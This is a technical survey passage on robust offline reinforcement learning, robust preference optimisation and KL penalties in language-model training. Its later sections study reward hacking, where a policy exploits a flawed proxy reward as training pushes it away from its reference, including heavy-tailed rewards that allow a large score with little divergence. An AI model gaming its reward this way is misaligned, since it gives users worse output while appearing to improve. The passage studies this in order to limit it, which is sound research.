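Many offline algorithms don't explicitly define an ambiguity set but behave as though they used one. An appendix to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the corresponding set for each of several families of algorithms.

The first family includes BCQ, BEAR, EMaQ and implicit Q-learning. In idealised form, these algorithms back up the highest value among the actions that the data contain for the next state. Ni and colleagues prove that if the updates converge, they solve a robust MDP. Its ambiguity set contains only the estimated model for recorded state-action pairs. For every unrecorded pair, it contains all reward distributions between −r_max and r_max, followed by a state that the learner never leaves, with the same range of rewards. The worst case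 is a reward of −r_max for ever, as it was for the hopping robot, so the learner avoids unrecorded actions whenever it can.

This set allows for no error at recorded pairs. It treats a pair with one record as just as reliable as a pair with 1,000, so in the three-arm bandit the learner would still choose the arm with four lucky records. The set also doesn't protect against changes in the environment, unless they affect only untried actions. Practical versions train neural networks, which make the distinction between recorded and unrecorded pairs less sharp.

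A second family, which includes RAMBO, trains a model of the environment to lower the policy's estimated return. Its set contains every model whose divergence from the estimated one, averaged over the data, is at most some ε. Because the limit applies to the average, a model in the set can have large errors at rare state-action pairs. If the average total-variation distance may be 0.01 and a pair accounts for 1% of the data, the model can have a completely different next-state distribution at that pair, as long as it matches the estimate everywhere else. At a pair that accounts for half of the data, at most 2% of the probability can move. The set is therefore wide where records are few, without counting them explicitly, but it isn't rectangular, because all the pairs share one limit.

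Algorithms such as MOPO, which subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward, correspond to a softer version. The adversary may choose any model but pays α times its divergence from the true one. With KL, the worst-case value of the next state is −α log E[exp(−V/α)], which is the dual formula with a fixed λ and without its last term. For large α, this is approximately

E[V] − Var[V] / (2α).

With the first treatment and α = 1.17, the exact value is 0.852 and the approximation gives 0.862. The penalty is proportional to the variance of the next state's value.

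Real algorithms match this formula less closely. The variance in the formula measures how much outcomes vary by chance in the true environment, and it can be large even when the learner knows every probability exactly. Algorithms in this family mostly use disagreement within an ensemble of models, which is meant to measure the learner's lack of knowledge. Ni and colleagues point out that the variance across an ensemble reflects both chance and lack of knowledge, and they treat it as a practical substitute for the penalty in the derivation.

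### How much data a robust policy needs

Even with a fixed radius, the learner has to estimate the nominal model, which can take many records when some transitions are rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.001 and the KL radius is 0.05, so the worst-case rate is 0.023. A sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no failures. The estimated worst-case rate is then zero, so an error of 0.001 in the nominal model causes an error of 0.023 in the worst-case rate.

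Two papers from late 2026 examine how many samples robustness requires. Both assume a simulator that can produce any number of next states for every state-action pair, so coverage is not a problem. For an ordinary MDP, the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best policy is of order |S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²). In November, Wang and colleagues proved that a robust MDP with KL sets needs no more than this order if the radius is below both (1 − γ)² and the smallest positive transition probability p. With γ = 0.99, the radius must be below 0.0001. A set that small protects against very little, since it raises a failure rate of 0.100 to only 0.104.

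Larger radii require more samples. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and a radius of 0.05, their bounds put the number of samples between about 5 and 70 times the ordinary number, leaving out constants and logarithms. If p is one in a million, the bounds are about 25 and more than 400,000 times the ordinary number. The lower bound proves that rare transitions can be a real obstacle for any algorithm, but the gap between the bounds is too wide for a designer to work out how much data to collect.

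Once the radius reaches log(1/p), the number of samples required is on the order of |S||A|/p and no longer depends on ε. The learner then needs to know only which next states are possible, so seeing each of them once is enough. This makes the problem easier to learn, but the learner chooses a policy as if every action will have its worst possible outcome.

Sets based on other distances avoid the dependence on p in this setting. For γ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.05, earlier results collected by Wang and colleagues imply that total variation sets need about a fifth of the ordinary number of samples, while chi-squared sets need between 6 and 23 times the ordinary number. These figures use the same radius for both distances, which does not give the same amount of protection.

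Lu and colleagues' results, from September, concern tasks that go on indefinitely, where the goal is the highest average reward per step. They assume that every state can be reached from every other under some policy, except for states that all policies eventually leave for good. (Total-variation and Wasserstein sets do not need this assumption.) Estimating the best worst-case average reward to within ε takes a number of samples of order

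|S||A| × span² / (p ε²),

and learning a policy that comes within ε of it takes order |S||A| × span² / (p² ε²). With p = 0.01, the extra factors are 100 and 10,000. The span measures how much the starting state matters, as the difference in long-run value between the best and the worst state.

For KL sets with a separate set for each pair, p also limits the radius, which must be below log(1/(1 − p)), or about 0.01 when p = 0.01. At that radius the adversary could remove a transition altogether, and part of the state space might become unreachable. Lu and colleagues' upper bound on the span for KL sets grows like (2/p) to the power |S| − 1, which is about 5 × 10²⁰ for ten states and p = 0.01. They also construct problems in which the span grows like (1/p) to the same power.

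For total variation, the span is at most 1/radius, or 20 at a radius of 0.05. The adversary can send the learner to the worst state with 5% probability at every step, so the learner's starting state hardly matters after about 20 steps.

Simulations with all the sets and both kinds of rectangularity confirmed that the error falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples per pair. In the main test problem, however, the transition probabilities were 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, so these runs don't show how rare transitions affect the error.

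### Robust training on human preferences

Developers have also applied DRO to language models that learn from human preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which an annotator preferred. For each pair it computes a margin,

m = β [ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ],

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the other one and π_ref the reference policy. Training minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−m)), which pushes the margin up. The average is over the annotators and prompts in the data, and the model's users may differ from both.

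Robust versions of preference optimisation minimise the average loss under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) gives more weight to whichever group of people the model currently serves worst. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts a Wasserstein or KL ball around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels, which yields the methods WDPO and KLDPO.

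*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that only the labels need such protection. Developers control how they collect prompts and responses, and more data reduces the uncertainty about them but is unlikely to resolve what people really prefer. The argument is convincing for systematic errors. If an automated judge favours long answers, more of its labels only give a more precise estimate of its bias. Careless mistakes, however, average out when several people judge the same pair.

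Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, give each source of shift its own radius. For labels, they assume that up to a fraction ρ could be the wrong way round. Flipping a label changes the loss from log(1 + e^(−m)) to log(1 + e^m), which is larger by exactly m. The worst-case loss for a positive margin is therefore

log(1 + e^(−m)) + ρm.

The ordinary DPO loss always falls as the margin m grows, but this loss is lowest at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ = 0.05, that margin is 2.94, and the model gives the recorded preference a 95% probability. The method also makes small adversarial changes to the numerical representation of prompts and shifts weight towards the groups with the highest loss.

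Jian and Yang tested the method on text labelled by emotion, using two small models. They formed six groups by clustering the text, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and changed the preferences by mixing two reward functions in new proportions. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the accuracy in the worst group, in percent, was:

| Training method | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift | All three |
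|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| WDPO | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| TPO, group part only | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
| TPO, prompt part only | 80.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 79.7 |
| TPO, label part only | 78.0 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| Full TPO | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 79.9 |

The full method did best in three of the four columns, but its individual parts did not mainly protect against the shifts they were designed for. When the groups changed, the group part gained only 0.6 points over DPO, while the prompt part gained 4.3. The prompt part also did best when the preferences changed. Some of the improvement probably comes from training on perturbed prompts having a general smoothing effect, rather than from the ambiguity set containing the right changes. Robust training also did not always help. On Llama-3.2-1B with all three shifts, WDPO reached 81.2% in the worst group,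 compared with 82.6% for plain DPO. Because the groups were clusters of text, the experiment can't show how the method would treat real groups of people.

Performance also depends on the radius ρ. When Jian and Yang trained Llama-3.1-8B on a broader dataset, it scored 75.4% on an instruction-following test with DPO, 79.6% with TPO at ρ = 0.005 and 77.5% with TPO at ρ = 0.01.

Some annotators rank a whole list of responses. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a total-variation ambiguity set over the possible rankings. A list of ten has more than 3.6 million orderings, but the worst one is the reverse of the model's current ranking, so sorting is enough to find it. In experiments, the method largely preserved performance with clean labels and improved it with noisy ones.

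Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply DRO during reinforcement learning. They cut each response into spans at words the model was unsure of, compute a loss for each span, and give more weight to spans with high losses. They take the weights from the worst case in a KL set or from an approximation to the worst case in a chi-squared set. The approximation adds a multiple of the losses' standard deviation to their average.

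When Llama3-8B was trained on 10,000 mathematics problems, adding chi-squared DRO to the training method raised accuracy from 73.2% to 78.7% on school arithmetic and from 18.0% to 22.4% on 500 competition problems. On the arithmetic problems in Spanish, the gain was only 0.8 points with chi-squared and 1.6 with KL. When the training and test problems came from the same dataset, neither version improved on the original method. On programming tasks with Qwen3-8B, the KL version gained 2.7 points on one benchmark and lost 2.4 on another. Each result comes from a single training run, and the gain on the competition problems is 22 problems.

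The small gain in Spanish is what one would expect from these sets. Their nominal distribution is made up of spans from the model's own responses in the current training batch, and the worst case only reweights those spans. If every span in the batch is in English, no distribution in either set includes a Spanish span, whatever the radius.

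## What does a KL penalty towards a reference model limit?

An ambiguity set restricts what an adversary may do to the environment. A KL penalty uses the same kind of divergence to restrict what the learner may do to its own policy. For a prompt x and a response y, the learner maximises

J_β(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward, π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets how much reward a departure from the reference has to earn.

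### The reference policy, reweighted

The best policy for this objective has a simple formula. For a single prompt, the divergence is an average log-ratio under π, so both terms are averages under π and combine into

J_β(π) = −β E_π[ ln( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ) ].

Let Z be the average of exp(r(y)/β) under the reference, and let

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

which sums to one over all responses. Substituting π\* gives

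J_β(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*. The solution is therefore the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β).

Suppose the reference gives an excellent response, with reward 1, 1% of the time and an ordinary one, with reward 0.5, the rest of the time. With β = 0.2, the solution gives the excellent response 11% of the time. With β = 0.1 this rises to 60%, and with β = 0.05 to more than 99%. A response that the reference never gives still has probability zero, whatever its reward.

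Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward, even if hundreds of others are nearly as good. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They argue that it would be a fault even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a language model should produce varied text. They interpret the reference as a prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π\* as the updated distribution. This interpretation explains the form of the penalty but, as they concede, gives little guidance on settings such as β.

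The other common reason for the penalty is distrust of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the reward signal as at best a proxy, so training on it needs some form of regularisation. A penalty that keeps text fluent and varied may not be the right one to guard against errors in the reward.

### How training uses the penalty in 2026

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a training algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. In the standard form described in *expo* (2026), it penalizes each token by a fixed β times an estimate of the divergence from a frozen reference model. The divergence of a whole response is the sum over its tokens, so a small per-token figure can be misleading. An average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens.

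Some researchers keep the penalty because of failures they have seen or expect. *TEMPO* (2026) uses β = 0.05 to keep the output distribution from collapsing, as it did in early experiments. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials, uses the penalty to prevent degraded language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs".

Some projects train without the KL penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics problems, removed it because the policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of two GPUs. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) also uses no penalty and no reference model. Both projects check outcomes automatically, which may leave fewer errors in the reward for the policy to exploit. But *expo* also uses an automatic checker and starts from an objective with the penalty, so the type of reward does not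 by itself determine whether a project uses one. These are all research projects, and the largest developers may do something else.

A third variant measures the divergence from a recent copy of the policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) does this in its GRPO baseline, with β = 0.04, for models trained from scratch. Without the penalty, error increased during training when the only reward came at the end. This variant stabilises each round of updates but does not limit the total change, because many small changes can add up to a large one. Clipping the probability ratios between successive policies, as *Aryabhata 2* does, has the same limitation.

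### How likely can a bad event become?

Suppose the reference model produces some bad response, such as a leak of private data, with probability p, and the new policy produces it with probability q. How large can q be for a given KL divergence?

Sorting all responses into "bad" and "not bad" can only lower the divergence, so

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The right-hand side equals q ln(1/p) + (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − p)) minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. That entropy is at most ln 2, and the middle term is never negative. Hence

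q ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

For a one-in-a-million event, ln(1/p) is 13.8:

| Limit on the new policy | Highest probability of the event |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 0.12 |
| KL divergence of 10 nats | 0.77 |
| Chi-squared divergence of 10 | 0.003 |
| Probability ratio of at most 100 | 0.0001 |

The KL figures are close to what a policy can reach. Without the rounding up to ln 2, they would be 0.095 and 0.76, which a policy attains by raising the probability of the bad event and scaling down the probabilities of all other outcomes in proportion. At 13.8 nats or more, the policy can produce the bad event every time.

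Training reports usually average the divergence over prompts, which can hide large divergences on a few of them. An average of 1 nat could mean 10 nats on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest. On the prompts with 10 nats, the event could have a probability of 0.77.

The chi-squared divergence averages the squared ratio, so it increases much more than KL when a rare event becomes common. In the two-outcome case it equals (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), so a limit of 10 gives q ≤ p + √(10p), or about 0.003. The policy that reaches 0.095 with 1 nat of KL has a chi-squared divergence of about 9,000.

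Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, cap the probability ratio itself. A quantilizer ranks the reference's responses by reward and picks at random from the top fraction, here the top 1%. No response can become more than 100 times as likely as under the reference, so a one-in-a-million event has a probability of at most one in 10,000. More generally, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the reference, whatever form the harm takes. Among all policies within the same cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected reward. In the example above, it always gives the excellent response.

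Suppose a policy samples from the top 1% of a reference model's responses, ranked by reward. It makes no response more than 100 times as likely as the reference does, so a bad event with probability one in a million under the reference has probability at most one in 10,000 under the new policy. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A KL limit of 4.6 nats would allow the same event a probability of up to 0.38, so the divergence alone does not show how safe a policy is. Sampling 100 responses from the reference and keeping the one with the highest reward also gives the 100-fold cap, since the chance that any of the 100 is bad is at most 100 times the chance that a single response is. But if the reference behaves badly 1% of the time, the cap allows the new policy to behave badly every time.

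A bounded reward also limits how far the penalised solution π\* can move any probability from its value under the reference model. If rewards range over an interval of length R, the ratio of the two probabilities lies between exp(−R/β) and exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 1, a one-in-a-million event can become at most 2.7 times as likely. With β = 0.1, its probability can reach 0.022. With β = 0.05, the cap on the ratio exceeds 400 million, which is too high to limit that event's probability. If the reward has no upper limit, the ratio has no cap, which matters when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed.

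The direction of the divergence also matters. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji et al., 2026) studies the reversed penalty KL(π_ref ‖ π), which some training methods use. This penalty mainly penalises a policy for making the reference's responses less likely, and it stays finite even if the policy adds responses that the reference never gives. A limit of 1 nat in this direction lets the one-in-a-million event rise to a probability of 0.63.

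For a model that only writes text, the cap exp(R/β) applies to the whole response, because each token is just added to the text before it. The cap can fail when the environment responds randomly, as it does for an agent using tools or a doctor treating a patient. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 50% chance of a large reward. After each failure, the penalised policy is more likely than the reference to try again. On a path with 20 failures, the 20 ratios between these probabilities multiply, and their product can exceed the cap even though the path may earn nothing.

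Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, bounds this effect. With rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 1/(1 − γ), an event along the path that has probability p under the reference has a probability of at most

( p × exp(2.75H/β) )^(1/(1 + 6H/β))

under the penalised optimum. For p = one in a million, this is 0.0013 when β = 6H and 0.21 when β = H. The cap for text would give 0.0000027 in the second case. Liu's examples prove that some increase beyond that cap is unavoidable, though a much smaller one than the bound allows.

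### Is a KL penalty a form of pessimism?

A KL penalty towards a reference model is pessimistic in one exact sense. For any policy, the penalised objective equals the lowest expected reward over all reward functions r′ for which the average of exp((r − r′)/β) under the reference is at most 1. This ambiguity set includes cases where the learned reward r overrates a response with reference probability p by as much as β ln(1/p).

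That allowance should resemble the errors that limited data produce. Suppose the reference model has generated 10,000 responses to one prompt, each with a recorded reward between 0 and 1. The table compares the half-width of the 95% confidence interval from Hoeffding's inequality with the penalty on a policy that always gives the same response.

| Reference probability | Expected records | Half-width | KL penalty, β = 0.05 | Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.001 |
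|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.009 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.46 | 10 |

Each time the response becomes ten times rarer, the half-width roughly triples, while the KL penalty rises by only 0.115. The KL penalty is too large for the common response and too small for the rarest. The chi-squared penalty grows faster than the half-width. Adding a constant of 0.046 makes it at least as large as the half-width in every row, without changing how the policies rank.

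Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, make this argument for models trained on human comparisons. They define the coverage C(π) as the probability ratio π/π_ref, averaged under π, which is one plus the chi-squared divergence. If a learned reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on responses from the reference, its average error under π is at most about ε√C(π). For any β,

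ε√C(π) ≤ βC(π) + ε²/(4β).

A chi-squared penalty therefore cancels the error for every policy, up to the constant ε²/(4β), but a penalty that grows only with the logarithm of the ratio can't.

Their algorithm, χPO, is a small change to DPO. In DPO, a response's implied reward is β ln z plus a constant, where z is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). χPO replaces ln z with z + ln z, which corresponds to using a chi-squared penalty and a KL penalty together. To make a response 100 times as likely as under π_ref, the data have to support a reward advantage of 103.6β, compared with 4.6β in DPO. The KL part only keeps every probability above zero, which the formula requires.

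Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy π̂ satisfies the following for every comparator π, up to a constant factor:

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ V e^(2R) √(C(π)L/n) + βC(π) + V² e^(4R) L/(βn).

Here n is the number of comparisons, L is ln(|Π|/δ) for a class of |Π| policies, R is the highest possible reward, and V is an upper bound on the differences between implied rewards. If β is too large, the policy stays too close to the reference and the second term grows, while if β is too small, the policy fits errors in the reward and the third term grows. With the best β for a given comparator, only the first term remains.

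Here J is the true expected reward, without a penalty. When the comparator is the reference policy, C is 1, so χPO gives safe policy improvement with a slack that shrinks like 1/√n.

The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the optimum for the combined penalty, that the responses come from the reference model, and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model and is about 7 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can form a cycle, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of a single policy.

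The best β, like the best λ in conservative Q-learning, depends on the comparator's coverage, which is unknown. Choosing β without knowing this coverage weakens the first term from √C to C.

An example from the paper shows how the KL solution fails. The reference model chooses action 0, which has a reward of 0.5, half of the time. It chooses actions 1 and 2 with probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons in the data. One of these two actions has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner is not told which. Action 3 has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. There is roughly a 14% chance that neither action 1 nor action 2 appears in the data, and the learner may then assign the reward of 1 to the wrong one.

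With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL solution chooses the worthless action 96% of the time and loses 0.48 compared with always taking action 0. With the same β, the combined-penalty solution chooses it 0.5% of the time and loses 0.003. Raising β reduces the KL solution's loss to a minimum of about 0.03, near β = 0.15, where it still takes the worthless action too often and leaves too much probability on action 3. At β = 0.05, the KL solution makes both recorded actions less likely than under the reference. Several groups have observed that DPO likewise lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses in its data.

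Huang and colleagues also trained a model with about a billion parameters to summarise posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the table shows how often they won, in percent, on average over three runs:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
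| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The best results of the two methods differ by less than their standard errors. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates a poor setting, which is useful when nobody can test many. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, since the χPO policy stayed closer to the reference for the same β, even when measured by KL. The experiment covers one small model and one task, so it supports the theory but doesn't show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

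### When plain estimates are enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict this. They estimate the reward from comparisons, put the estimate into the formula for π\* without any allowance for error, and prove that the result is close to the penalised optimum. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is within ε of the optimum once the number of comparisons reaches

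(6/β) × exp(1 + 2/β) × C × ln(N/δ) / ε.

N is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures how well the data cover the reference policy, so it is 1 if the reference produced the data.

The proof uses the same cap, exp(1/β), that makes the penalty look weak in Huang and colleagues' analysis. No candidate solution can exceed this cap, so data from the reference cover all of them to some extent. This gives a greedy learner the all-policy coverage it needs, but the coverage coefficient can be as large as exp(1/β).

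The factor (6/β) × exp(1 + 2/β) is about 120 when β = 1 and about 80 billion when β = 0.1, so the guarantee is practical only when the penalty allows little change. With β = 1, the probability of the excellent response in the earlier example rises only from 1% to 1.6%. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, which also used β = 1 and collected new comparisons during training, plain estimates did nearly as well as optimistic ones.

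Explicitly allowing for error in the reward estimates removes the exponential sample requirement. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) subtract a confidence width from each estimated reward before using the formula, much as pessimistic reward models do for language models. The required sample size then grows with 1/β and with a measure of how well the data cover the penalised optimum. They prove that some dependence on this coverage is unavoidable with a KL penalty. For penalties with enough curvature everywhere, such as chi-squared, a learner can approach the penalised optimum without pessimism or any coverage assumption.

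*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di et al., 2026) determines the best possible rate for a finite number of prompts and responses, up to logarithmic factors. Let M be the number of prompts times the number of responses times the coverage coefficient. With n samples and penalty strength β, the loss of the paper's pessimistic algorithm is of order M/(βn) when the penalty is strong and √(M/n), the usual rate without a penalty, when it is weak. For M = 100 and n = 10,000, the loss is about 0.01 at β = 1 and 0.1 at β = 0.1, and it stays at about 0.1 for smaller β.

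Omitting the allowance can do more harm over many steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) analyses Q-learning with and without pessimism over H steps. Without pessimism, the bound on the data needed contains the factor exp(H(H + 1)/β), which is about 10¹³ for five steps and β = 1. The bound with pessimism does not contain this factor. Both are upper bounds, so they do not prove that Q-learning without pessimism needs that much data.

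Liu proves that plain estimates can fail. In the example, the reference takes a main action half of the time, and this action leads to a permanently good state with probability 0.75. The rest of the time, it takes one of many rare actions, each of which leads there with probability 0.5. All other outcomes are permanently bad.

With γ = 0.99 and 200,000 recorded transitions, the example has 2,000 rare actions and about 2,000 decisions, since a decision occurs about once in 100 transitions. About 300 of the rare actions appear exactly once, with a good outcome. These actions look certain to succeed, so the penalised solution moves most of its probability to them. The expected loss is at least 8.9 for any β up to 2.8, on a problem where returns can reach nearly 100.

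Liu's pessimistic estimator avoids this because it makes a large deduction for any action with only one record. As the dataset and the number of rare actions grow together, its loss tends to zero, but the plain estimator's does not. The data cover the best policy well throughout, so the plain estimator itself causes the failure, not a lack of information.

Pessimism can do worse when the penalty is much stronger. In a simulation with β = 8H, Liu found that the plain estimator lost less than either pessimistic version. It is still unknown whether pessimism is ever necessary at large β.

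The training projects above that report a β use 0.05 or less. If their rewards range from 0 to 1, Wu and colleagues' factor is at least 10¹⁹, far too large to justify plain estimates. The comparison is only rough, because GRPO often rescales rewards and collects new scores as it trains. Still, it suggests that a KL penalty of the usual strength cannot replace an allowance for error.

### A fast rate towards a penalised target

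Most of these results from 2025 and 2026 are "fast rates", meaning that the number of samples the learner needs to get within ε of the optimum is proportional to 1/ε, rather than 1/ε² as in ordinary offline learning. At ε = 0.01, that is 100 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring other factors.

Because J_β(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*), a policy's loss is β times its divergence from π\*. If two responses are equally good and equally common, and the learner overrates one by e, the odds between them shift by a factor of exp(e/β) and the loss is about e²/(8β). At β = 1, an error of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.00125, and an error of 0.01 gives a loss one hundredth as large. Since the error shrinks like 1/√n, the loss shrinks like 1/n.

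Without the penalty, a small error can switch the choice from the best response to one that is worse by nearly e, so the loss shrinks only like 1/√n.

But this loss is the shortfall in penalised reward. If π̂ is within ε of the penalised optimum, then for any other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ε.

As with conservative Q-learning, this guarantees safe improvement on the reference in true reward, up to a slack of ε that shrinks at the fast rate. When the comparison is with a better policy, the middle term remains however much data the learner has. In the example with the excellent response, the penalised optimum at β = 0.1 earns 0.80 on average, while always giving the excellent response would earn 1. Always giving that response has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference, so the guarantee allows for a shortfall of 0.46 even when ε is zero.

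Lowering β reduces this term but increases the number of samples needed. Reducing the term to ε requires β = ε/KL, so a sample size proportional to 1/(βε) becomes proportional to KL/ε². With ε = 0.01 and a KL of 4.6 nats, 1/(βε) rises from 1,000 at β = 0.1 to about 46,000. Zhao and colleagues note that learning to maximise reward without the penalty takes at least on the order of 1/ε² samples.

Even the comparison with the reference depends on the reward recorded in the data. The theorems assume that errors in those rewards average out. If raters consistently favour long summaries, J in the guarantee includes that bias. A policy can then score higher than the reference on J and still write worse summaries.

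## How can a policy exploit a flawed reward while staying close to its reference?

Measuring the gap between a policy's score and its real quality takes more human ratings than most projects can collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with six billion parameters instead of human raters. They treated its score as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked both models' scores, the proxy's and the larger model's.

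### True reward rises, then falls

The proxy reward kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the true reward rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in true reward by

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Gao and colleagues modelled the resulting gain in true reward as d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The constants α and β depend on the reward model (this β is not the strength of a penalty). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and returns to zero at 25 nats. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so true reward fell more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results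 up to about 6 nats, and it also predicted results at 10 nats.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it acted like early stopping, and the policy settled at a smaller divergence. Compared with an unpenalised run at the same divergence, its true reward was about the same but its proxy reward was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

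They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method may be wasteful or harmful for another. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the true reward, while a well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal with little KL.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. It fits the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

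The comparison with early stopping has held up less well. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) describes training in stages, where the current policy becomes the new reference at the start of each stage. In theory, k stages with penalty strength β have the same optimum as a single stage with β/k, because each stage multiplies the reference by exp(r/β) once more. The proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher when training in stages. The true reward evidently depends on the path training takes, which the formula for the optimum does not include.

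Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no policy can gain more than

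σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. The K term is the most that any reweighting of normal rewards can achieve. The other term arises because the learner knows nothing about responses that appear in no comparison. At most about 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt, and the best of that many normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above the average.

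If pM is 1,000, the bound stops rising at 7.6 nats, where the gain is 3.9σ. Ten times as much data moves that point by only about 2.3 nats, to 9.9 nats, where the gain is 4.5σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a true reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool and did not train a policy. A trained policy might find exploits that no pool of 8,192 samples contains.

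### Rare responses with enormous rewards

Extreme rewards are very rare under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when they are more common. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

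Their first theorem takes any heavy-tailed reward distribution under the reference. However high a mean one asks for, and however small a KL divergence, some other distribution achieves both. The construction takes all responses with a reward above t and raises their total probability to c/t, scaling down the rest. Each of these responses is worth more than t, so the mean rises by at least about c. The divergence is about

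(c/t) × ln(1 / P(reward > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

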